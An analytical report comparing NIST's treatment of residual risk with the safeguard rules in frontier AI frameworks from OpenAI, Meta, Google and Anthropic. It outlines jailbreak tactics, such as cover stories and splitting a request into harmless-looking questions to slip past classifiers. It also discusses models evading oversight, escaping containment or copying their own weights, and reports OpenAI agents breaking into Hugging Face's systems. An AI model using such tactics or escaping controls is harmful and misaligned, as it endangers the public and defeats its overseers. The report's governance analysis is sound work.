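# Safeguard levels and the acceptance of residual risk in frontier AI safety frameworks, compared with NIST risk treatment

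## What do risk treatment and residual risk mean in NIST's framework?

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a set of guidelines for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards, released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to the agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had directed NIST to write the guidelines. The executive summary of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) offers them to organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, so they cover both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains a large language model.

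Many of the companies that train the most capable models have also published risk policies, called frontier frameworks. Each covers a few severe risks (the standard example is help with building a biological weapon) and sets out the safeguards a model needs once it can contribute to that kind of harm. Under both NIST's framework and the developers' policies, safeguards usually reduce a risk without removing it, and somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. NIST's vocabulary for that decision comes from general risk management, which makes it a useful standard of comparison for the developers' policies.

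NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out how people will use a system and what could go wrong; under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks; and under Manage, it acts on them. Each function has numbered parts, which NIST writes as outcomes to achieve and does not intend as a checklist. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. It covers risk treatment and residual risk mainly in MANAGE 1.1 to 1.4.

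### MANAGE 1.1 to 1.4 in a pharmacy

Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants to put a chat assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. After a trial, the chain expects 100,000 conversations a year (all the figures are invented). It expects the assistant to give the wrong opening hours in about 3,000 of them, tell a parent the wrong dose for a child in 400, and wrongly call a prescription drug safe to combine with an over-the-counter product in ten. It also expects one leak of customers' chats every twenty years. These figures describe the inherent risk, meaning the risk the assistant would pose with no safeguards.

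Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation decides whether the system does its intended job and whether to keep building it or put it into use. The chain asks whether the assistant can answer customers' actual questions, and whether hiring another pharmacist for the telephone line would be better. NIST publishes suggestions for each part of the framework in an online companion called the Playbook. Its chapter on this function, NIST's *Manage*, describes a formal weighing of risks against benefits as standard practice and warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given task.

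It is a little odd that this step comes first, because the chain can hardly tell whether to launch before it knows how far it can reduce the 400 wrong doses. NIST wants organisations to work iteratively and move back and forth between functions, so the sensible reading is that the chain decides provisionally and revisits the decision once it knows what treatment has achieved.

Under MANAGE 1.2, the organisation prioritises the treatment of its documented risks by impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods. Wrong opening hours are by far the most common error, but they go to the bottom of the list because a wasted trip is a small harm. The ten bad answers about drug combinations go to the top, since one of them could kill someone. Considering available methods could be a problem, because a grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce could be ranked below a smaller one that is easy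 to fix. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, partly guards against this by calling for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process for the highest risks.

Under MANAGE 1.3, the organisation develops, plans and documents responses to the risks it deems high priority. NIST names four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk.

To mitigate a risk is to make the harm less likely or less severe. The chain adds a rule that passes questions about very young children to a human pharmacist, and the rule halves the wrong doses, from 400 a year to 200. To avoid a risk is to give up the activity that produces it, as the chain does when it blocks every question about combining prescription drugs. To transfer a risk is to make another party bear the loss, usually through insurance or a contract; the software supplier agrees to pay the costs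 of any leak. To accept a risk is to go ahead with it as it stands, which is how the chain deals with the wrong opening hours. (Strictly, opening hours never rank as high priority, so MANAGE 1.3 calls for no decision about them at all. Plenty of small risks will go through by default in this way.)

An organisation that reduces a risk without eliminating it, and then goes ahead, has accepted the risk that remains. This is easy to miss because NIST lists mitigating and accepting as separate options among its four. Once the chain has halved the wrong doses, 200 remain. It can mitigate further, drop questions about doses altogether, or launch. If it launches, it has accepted those 200 wrong doses, whether or not anyone has written that down.

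In ordinary risk management, "treatment" covers choosing any of the four responses and carrying it out. NIST's introduction to the Manage function uses the word more narrowly, for plans to respond to, recover from and communicate about incidents or events, which sounds like what the chain does after a child has taken the wrong dose. In MANAGE 1.2, NIST clearly means the wider sense, since an organisation that prioritises treatment by likelihood is planning for harm that has not yet happened. The wider sense also makes the framework comparable with the developers' policies.

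Finally, under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents the negative residual risks to "downstream acquirers" of the system and to end users. If the chain licenses its assistant to independent pharmacies, those shops are downstream acquirers and the customers who type the questions are end users, but a child who takes the wrong dose is neither. In *Framing Risk*, NIST says residual risk also reaches affected individuals and communities, so their omission from MANAGE 1.4 may be a drafting accident. The omission matters more for a model that could help someone make a weapon than for a pharmacy assistant, because most of the weapon's victims would be people who had never used the model.

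### Two definitions of residual risk

NIST defines residual risk in two different ways. In *Framing Risk*, it is "risk remaining after risk treatment", a definition borrowed from ISO Guide 73, a risk management vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization. In MANAGE 1.4, it is "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

The difference between the two definitions matters for the half-mitigated risk. Under the Guide 73 definition, the chain counts the wrong doses that still occur after the new rule takes effect and records 200 a year. Under the MANAGE 1.4 definition, it must first decide whether the risk of a wrong dose is unmitigated. One employee might say that the chain has mitigated this risk, so it does not belong in the sum. Another might take "unmitigated" to mean the part that mitigation failed to remove, record 200, and find no conflict with Guide 73. The wording of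 MANAGE 1.4 allows both readings. If the chain classifies each risk as a whole, as the first employee does, the two definitions lead to the following records.

| Risk | Before treatment | Response | Record under ISO Guide 73 | Record under MANAGE 1.4, risk by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for a child | 400 a year | Mitigate | 200 a year | No entry |
| Bad advice on drug combinations | 10 a year | Avoid | None, if the block holds | No entry |
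| Leak of customers' chats | One in 20 years | Transfer | One in 20 years, at the supplier's cost | One in 20 years |
| Wrong opening hours | 3,000 a year | Accept | 3,000 a year | 3,000 a year |

The last column is perverse because a shop that licensed the assistant would learn in full about the opening hours but nothing about 200 children a year.

The Playbook gives some support to reading the definition as excluding what remains of a mitigated risk, though one might object that no sensible person would read it that way. Under MANAGE 1.4, NIST says that organisations may choose to accept or transfer some of their documented risks, and describes these as "known as residual risk". That sentence omits mitigated risks. A few lines later NIST suggests also recording risks "subject to minimal mitigation", which partly fixes the omission but leaves unclear how much mitigation counts as minimal.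 Halving a risk might count. A filter that stopped 95 per cent of the wrong doses surely would not, even though twenty children a year would still get one. So the better an organisation treats a severe risk, the stronger its excuse for leaving the remainder out of the record, even where that remainder is still the worst risk on the list.

The word "sum" is also a problem, because the chain would need a common unit, presumably money, to add 200 wrong doses to one leak in twenty years. It would then have to put a price on the poisoning of a child. NIST's Measure function allows quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods but supplies no such unit. For risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure, NIST asks only that the organisation document them properly. Most organisations can probably do no better than a list of separate entries, some with numbers and some in words.

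The AI RMF itself gives a good reason to prefer Guide 73's definition of residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. MEASURE 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its residual negative risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk the organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. That comparison makes sense only if residual risk includes what is left of the risks the organisation has mitigated. On the risk-by-risk reading, the chain could pass the test with any number of wrong doses, provided it had done something about them. On Guide 73's definition, accepting risk means deciding to proceed with the remaining risk as it stands.

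### What the Playbook suggests, and what NIST leaves to the organisation

For MANAGE 1.4, NIST's Playbook suggests three actions. An organisation should document residual risks in its risk response plans, noting which risks it has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. It should have procedures for disclosing residual risks to the relevant downstream parties. It should also tell those parties the requirements for safe operation, the known limitations and any suggested warning labels. The pharmacy chain could do this on a single page, telling independent shops that the assistant still gives a wrong children's dose about 200 times a year, that the chain has accepted this risk, and that a warning should appear beside every answer about doses.

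NIST's advice on accepting risk appears under MANAGE 2.2, which covers sustaining the value of systems already in use, so a team that worked only through MANAGE 1.3 and 1.4 would miss it. NIST suggests that organisations document their risk tolerance decisions and risk acceptance procedures, and that they review insurance policies, warranties and contracts for risk transfer requirements. It does not specify what an acceptance procedure should contain or who should sign. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk, which is vaguer than US federal information security practice, where one named authorizing official accepts a system's risk.

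Both the framework and the Playbook are voluntary, and nobody certifies compliance. Dhiman (2026) stresses the lack of certification in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, which compares NIST's framework with the EU AI Act, a binding law, and ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for which accredited bodies issue certificates. The guidelines still have some indirect force. Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat them as an expected baseline, and that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for a legal defence, although the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

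NIST also sets no acceptable level of risk. In *Framing Risk*, the agency states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the level an organisation or a society can accept depends on the context. Organisations should follow any criteria set by law or their sector, and define a reasonable tolerance of their own where none exist. Two pharmacy chains could thus have the same assistant and the same 200 wrong doses, and one could launch it while the other refused, because the guidelines don't define how many wrong doses are too many.

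NIST comes close to setting a limit in one passage. It gives three examples of a system whose risk is unacceptable: serious damage is about to happen, severe harm is already under way, or "catastrophic risks are present". In such cases NIST wants the organisation to stop building and using the system, taking care to do so safely, and to resume only once it can manage the risks sufficiently. Catastrophic risk is the subject of every frontier framework, and on a strict reading the third example would stop a good deal of current AI development. But the passage's effect depends largely on when a catastrophic risk counts as present and what counts as managing it sufficiently, which NIST does not define.

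### The revision of the AI RMF

NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on its online copy of version 1.0, so the wording of MANAGE 1.1 to 1.4 may change. The only specific changes NIST mentions there come from the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes do not concern risk treatment. In the current Core, they most obviously affect other functions: GOVERN 3 covers workforce diversity, MAP 1.2 covers demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, and MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact. The Playbook's chapter on Manage does mention diversity, equity and inclusion, in a suggestion under MANAGE 2.1, but NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework.

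No public draft of the revision had been found by mid-November 2026, so it is unclear whether NIST will change the Manage function or reconcile its two definitions of residual risk. The latest wording known for December 2026 is from January 2023.

In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the four functions to systems that produce content such as text and images. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a similar profile on critical infrastructure. In July 2026 it published draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation, with comments due by 16 September. That draft is close in subject to the disclosures of MANAGE 1.4 but does not amend them. On 22 October NIST released a draft on enterprise-wide technology risk. The announcement, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" with cybersecurity and privacy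 among the disciplines that such risk management spans. The same phrase now heads the agency's topic page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST last modified that page on 30 September 2026, and the AI Risk Management Framework still appears there under its old name.

### What a frontier framework is

NIST leaves each organisation to decide what level of risk is tolerable, and a leading AI developer's frontier safety framework is the place to look for its decision. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing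 one, and four more joined later.

By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index at the time, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The policies change quickly. METR's December comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but METR's *Published company policies* shows that version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026, and now lists version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's report card on AI companies, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

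Most of these policies center on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that require the developer to strengthen its safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, has two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with only basic relevant training in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also requires them during development if the model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model.

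In risk management terms, a capability threshold is a rough marker of inherent risk. Google DeepMind comes close to saying this in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, where the thresholds are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The developer tests what a model can do and compares the result with the threshold to find out whether the risk needs treatment. The developer can't learn from this comparison how much risk will remain after treatment. The pharmacy chain would be in a similar position if it knew that its assistant answers questions about children's doses, and therefore needs a safety rule, but not how many wrong doses the assistant would still give with the rule in place.

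The treatment consists mostly of two kinds of safeguard. A deployment safeguard limits the harm from a model in use. The developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate classifiers that detect misuse, monitor accounts, or restrict who has access. METR found measures of this kind in all twelve policies. A security safeguard protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft or tampering, and eleven of the twelve policies include some. A developer needs both, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and access limits, and can train the refusals away. In NIST's vocabulary, both kinds are mitigation. Most of the policies also set conditions for stopping, which is closer to avoidance. Nine provide for halting a deployment if the safeguards are not ready in time, and eight provide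 for halting development.

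## Which safeguards must be in place before a capable model is released?

Developers combine several deployment safeguards because each one fails on some requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this defence in depth. If one safeguard fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff who can intervene. The large developers use much the same safeguards, but their frameworks differ mainly in how the developer decides that these are good enough for release.

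### One request and four layers

Suppose a man with a little training in biology wants to make a weapon and asks a chat model how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The model is capable of helping him. The first obstacle is refusal training, in which the developer uses many examples of dangerous requests to train the model to decline them. The model declines, so the man tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusals. He might claim to work on vaccines, or break his question into a dozen smaller ones that any student might ask. Refusal training can fail here because no developer can supply an example of every way to disguise a request.

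The next layer is a misuse classifier, a separate model that scores the user's messages and the replies and blocks any that score too high. A cover story that gets past the main model may not get past the classifier, which the developer has trained only to detect misuse. But the classifier can miss a dangerous request split into a dozen small questions, since none of them looks dangerous by itself. The developer also has to choose the score at which blocking starts, and a threshold strict enough to stop most weapon-makers will also stop some real vaccine researchers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* acknowledges a similar difficulty in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often want the same help, and the company plans to offer some abilities only to qualified and trusted customers.

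Account checks happen before a user types anything. The developer may verify users' identities, limit the most capable version to known customers, or refuse people it has already banned. These checks don't stop a malicious user with a clean record, and a banned user may come back under another name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests asking red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to see how many accounts they can open without detection.

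The last layer is monitoring and response. Automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns across conversations, so they may connect the dozen small questions that the classifier allowed one by one. The developer can then close the account, fix the weakness that the jailbreak exploited, or call the police, but by then the man may already have his answers. OpenAI claims only that monitors should stop or catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". That is more reassuring for fraud, where the harm grows with each victim, than for a weapon that needs only one successful attempt. Monitoring also can't detect the questions he asks another company's model.

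Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can understate how many dangerous requests get through, because the requests that get past the first safeguard are the best disguised, and the same disguises may work on the next. In an invented example, a model refuses 90 per cent of 1,000 dangerous requests. If a classifier stops 90 per cent of the remaining 100, ten get through, but if it stops only half, 50 do. A developer that tests each layer separately, on ordinary dangerous requests, will miss this difference.

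The number of layers also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights, only the model's refusals remain, and users can train those away just as a thief could. Meta therefore tests against different attackers for each type of release. For a closed release, it considers attackers who can send the model messages and know the best current jailbreaks. For an open release, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model.

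### The outcomes that OpenAI and Meta require

The latest version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI is known to have published is Version 2, dated 15 April 2025. When it published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

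OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level if it opens a new one with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

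At High, the required safeguards vary by category. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it requires those and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful ends of its own. For AI research, it lists only security controls. At Critical, OpenAI had not written safeguards for any of the three categories, and it called for halting further development until it had. That instruction became relevant in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that one of its models had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

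OpenAI's general rule for release is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To apply it, the company lists the plausible ways the harm could occur, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what threshold it must meet. Staff put the results in a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with its safeguards, describes how well they work, assesses the residual risk, and notes any limits to the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

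Appendix C of the framework illustrates what a convincing case might look like. For safeguards against malicious users, OpenAI would show that each plausible known route to severe harm is covered by at least one of three claims. The first is robustness, meaning that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. The second is that monitoring will catch misuse in time, and the third is that the people with access will not misuse the model. OpenAI would support robustness with red-teaming that records how much effort each successful attack took. For monitoring, it might measure how reliably the detectors work and how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak.

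OpenAI needs only one claim for each route to harm. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI release a model that helps a malicious user whenever he uses a known jailbreak, provided that the company expects to catch him afterwards. This fits poorly with the defence in depth that OpenAI described in November 2026, which is meant to avoid relying on any single safeguard.

The appendix does fix one mistake. OpenAI used to test safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test question scores very low on dangerous ability, even if a simple jailbreak would restore all of it.

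Against a misaligned model, OpenAI offers five possible claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harm on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions and stop harmful ones.
- It has no access to the tools or channels that it would need.

Possible safeguards include a second AI system that watches the model's actions, human approval for some of those actions, and logs that the model cannot edit. To test the oversight, a red-teamer might play a rogue model and see whether the monitors notice. OpenAI also proposes "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break out of weaker versions of the real controls. If it fails against the weaker controls, the real ones will probably contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems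 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain a highly capable model, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

But OpenAI presents everything in Appendix C as illustrative and warns against reading it as a definitive checklist, so the requirement depends almost entirely on what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what those words mean in practice when it launched version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, so it is not much of a commitment. That objection seems right, because OpenAI has to set a threshold for each safeguard but could choose 60 per cent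 or 99.9 per cent and comply either way.

Version 2 of Meta's framework, published on 7 April 2026, also requires an outcome and defines it a little more precisely. Meta rates a model as high risk if its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, such as a small group with little skill acquiring the means to make a known biological weapon. Meta may release such a model only after it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model, meaning one that could not substantially contribute to any such scenario.

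In the previous version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release". It is now "Deploy with mitigations". The rule for the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also lowered the threshold for both levels. A model used to qualify mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but a substantial contribution is now enough. As a result, more models count as high or critical risk, and Meta can release more of them.

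Meta also gives figures, which is unusual. Its example is BioTIER, a test whose questions have answers that could help someone develop biological weapons. The criteria for release include refusing or safely answering at least 80 per cent of the questions, and 40 per cent "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 20 per cent of the questions, presumably to someone who had used no jailbreak.

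The second figure is ambiguous. It may mean that each jailbreak can succeed on up to 60 questions, so someone who tried several might get answers to nearly all of them. Or it may mean that 40 questions must withstand every jailbreak in the set, which is stricter but still allows jailbreaks to succeed on the other 60. Meta calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise them, and has other safeguards besides refusals. But it is hard to see how a model that only just passed would be as safe as one that could not substantially contribute to an attack.

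### Google's three steps

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, has two kinds of threshold. Critical capability levels concern severe harm, as they did in version 3.0. Tracked capability levels, new in this version, concern harm that would be significant but not severe. Google does not define "severe" or "significant" numerically.

One tracked level covers models that an attacker could use to carry out a less severe chemical or biological attack. The other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

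A model that reaches either kind of level through its potential for misuse goes through three steps:

1. Staff develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains. They may draw on refusal training, monitoring, user verification, the detection and patching of jailbreaks, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. They test these measures, revise them, and test them again.
2. Before any external release, "the appropriate governance function" reviews the assessment and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.
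3. After release, staff may update the assessment and the safeguards in the light of incidents and other evidence. If a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) changes materially, it goes back for review.

The main difference between the levels is in the first step, where a tracked level requires only an assessment and a critical level also requires a safety case. For each critical level, but not for tracked levels, Google also sets early-warning thresholds and recommends a level of security for the model's weights. For the risks of automated AI research and misalignment, the three steps also apply to high-risk uses inside the company, since a model that evades oversight could do harm there without being released.

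In the assessment, Google's staff may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and what rival models already offer. A small private release may therefore need less protection than a public one. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model would add little to the danger. A malicious user's chances of success would then depend partly on the rival's lower standards.

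A fixed procedure helps because it requires somebody to write down an argument before the launch and gives the reviewers a chance to refuse. But the test in the second step is close to circular. Google will consider its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that the release increases the likelihood of harm only to an acceptable level, and the reviewers themselves decide what level is acceptable.

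### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic once had the most itemised standard of the four. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for sufficiently dangerous models. The company first activated them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established this.

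The deployment half of ASL-3 required safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic had to analyse the likely threats, build several layers of defence, test them with red teams, fix weaknesses quickly, and monitor use. It also had to vet any users who were given looser safeguards, and extend protection to models running on other companies' systems. For Claude Opus 4, the most important addition was a set of classifiers that checked requests and replies in real time for a narrow class of weapons-related content. OpenAI acknowledges that its Safeguards Reports parallel a feature of Anthropic's policy from this period.

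This list described kinds of work rather than exact controls. Its red-teaming item was more definite and required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Because the requirement was about consistent help, an attacker who got one useful answer in fifty attempts would not have shown that the safeguards had failed.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this structure. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers. Semafor reported at the time that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The classifiers and monitoring remained, but the policy now depends less on a standard fixed in advance and more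 on Anthropic's published reasoning about each risk.

### Could an outsider tell whether a developer had met its standard?

METR notes that the policies share common elements but each reflects a distinct approach to risk. Their deployment rules differ mainly in whether they require the developer to put certain controls in place, reach a certain outcome, or follow a certain process.

| Framework | Type of standard | Condition for releasing a dangerous model | What an outsider could check |
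|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Outcome, with an illustrative list of controls | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Whether OpenAI described its safeguards, but not whether they were sufficient |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Outcome, with illustrative pass marks | Risk falls to that of a "moderate or lower" model | Some test scores, if Meta publishes enough detail |
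| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Process | Reviewers find the residual risk acceptable | Very little |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | List of measures, tied to an outcome | Safeguards withstand persistent misuse | Whether each kind of measure existed |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Mainly process and disclosure | No fixed list of safeguards; Anthropic sets out its case in Risk Reports | Whether the published reasoning holds up |

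If an independent researcher used a jailbreak to get one dangerous answer from each company's model, she would have found a weakness, but she could hardly accuse any of the companies of breaking its own rules. OpenAI could reply that its monitors would have caught a real attacker, and Google could reply that its reviewers had allowed for occasional jailbreaks. Under ASL-3, Anthropic could have replied that one answer is not consistent help.

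She would have the best chance with Meta. She could put the BioTIER questions to the model, try the usual jailbreaks, and compare her score with the 40 per cent figure. Meta, too, could reply that the figure is illustrative and that she may have used different attacks. But Meta promises to describe its safeguards, test results and attacks, apart from redactions, in the report it publishes with each model, so the two sides would at least be arguing about the same number.

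The other companies promise less. OpenAI says it will publish information about the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold, possibly redacted or in summary. It will have outsiders attack those safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this and good testers are available. Google aims to inform the authorities when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but does not promise to publish its safety cases.

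OpenAI is now giving outsiders more access, though under separate agreements. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* named four independent evaluators that will work with the company's internal models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the other two will study training and the company's own alignment tests. This is an improvement on a redacted summary. But all four projects, as ITPro describes them, concern the models' behaviour, so we would learn little from them about how hard it is for someone to get past the refusals and classifiers.

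### Why developers want flexible standards

The most common reason for not fixing a list of safeguards in advance is that nobody knows which ones will suit the next model. Google says that it cannot always anticipate the right measures for models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold and the company can see what the threats are. OpenAI says that many of the techniques in its appendix still need further research. Meta prefers to model realistic attackers rather than work from a fixed list of attacks, which makes sense because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. A developer might apply every safeguard on a list several years old and still release a dangerous model.

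Safeguards also have drawbacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Strict classifiers block requests from honest scientists. Meta argues that a developer should not remove a model's benefits while reducing its risks. Google wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and accepts that its assessments will involve some subjective judgement.

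These are good reasons not to fix the controls in advance, but weaker reasons not to set the standard they must meet. A building code can require a door to resist fire for thirty minutes without specifying its material. A developer could likewise commit to releasing a model only if, say, a skilled red team fails to get consistent help with a weapon after 2,000 hours of work, and let its engineers decide how to meet that standard.

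Jailbreaks may be less predictable than fire, and developers might end up training their models to pass the test. But a developer can revise the test every year, and Meta already keeps some of its evaluations from the staff who train its models, to reduce the risk of training to the test. The larger obstacle may be that a company with a public pass mark would sometimes have to announce that it had failed.

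Google also argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. This is true of safeguards against misuse, because a malicious user can take his question to whichever capable model has the weakest defences. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its protections stay stronger than the rival's. But if safeguards work best when every developer has them, developers need a standard that they can check in one another's models, and "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" are too vague for that.

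## How well must a model's weights be protected?

A malicious user who cannot find a model with weak safeguards may try to steal one with strong safeguards. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Running a large model requires expensive chips, but the thief can rent them.

A developer can close an account or fix a jailbreak, but it cannot do either on a stolen copy of the weights, and the thief can share that copy with anyone. Any estimate of the risk left after deployment safeguards therefore assumes that nobody has stolen the weights.

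Google also wants to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights. An employee who could alter the file might remove the model's refusals before release, and customers would then receive the weakened model from the developer itself. The third danger Google lists is that a model might copy its own weights out of the company.

Security has to start earlier than most other safeguards, because a thief can copy a model long before its release. OpenAI requires security controls for a High model during development. Google likewise makes security a condition of further development, but it makes safeguards against misuse a condition only of external release. Google's timing leaves a small gap, because the company promises a full capability assessment only before the first external release. Until then, it relies on earlier checks and alert thresholds to identify models that may need stronger security.

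### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They define each level by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
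| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This way of setting a standard makes part of the residual risk visible. A developer that stops at level 3 has accepted the risk that a foreign intelligence service will steal its model. Some risk also remains from weaker attackers, such as criminals, because level 3 will only probably stop them. Level 5 was not achievable when RAND wrote the report, and RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

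### What Google recommends

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google recommends a security level for each of its five critical capability levels. Three of them get "2+", Google's own extension of RAND's level 2. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, and staff who hunt for intruders around the clock.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reason for this much security | Google's reason for not going higher |
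|---|---|---|---|
| Help groups with low to medium resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging | The groups that would gain most are unlikely to manage a theft on the scale of RAND's level 3 attackers |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm |
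| Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ | The manipulation could cause severe harm | The harm builds slowly, and society can defend itself |
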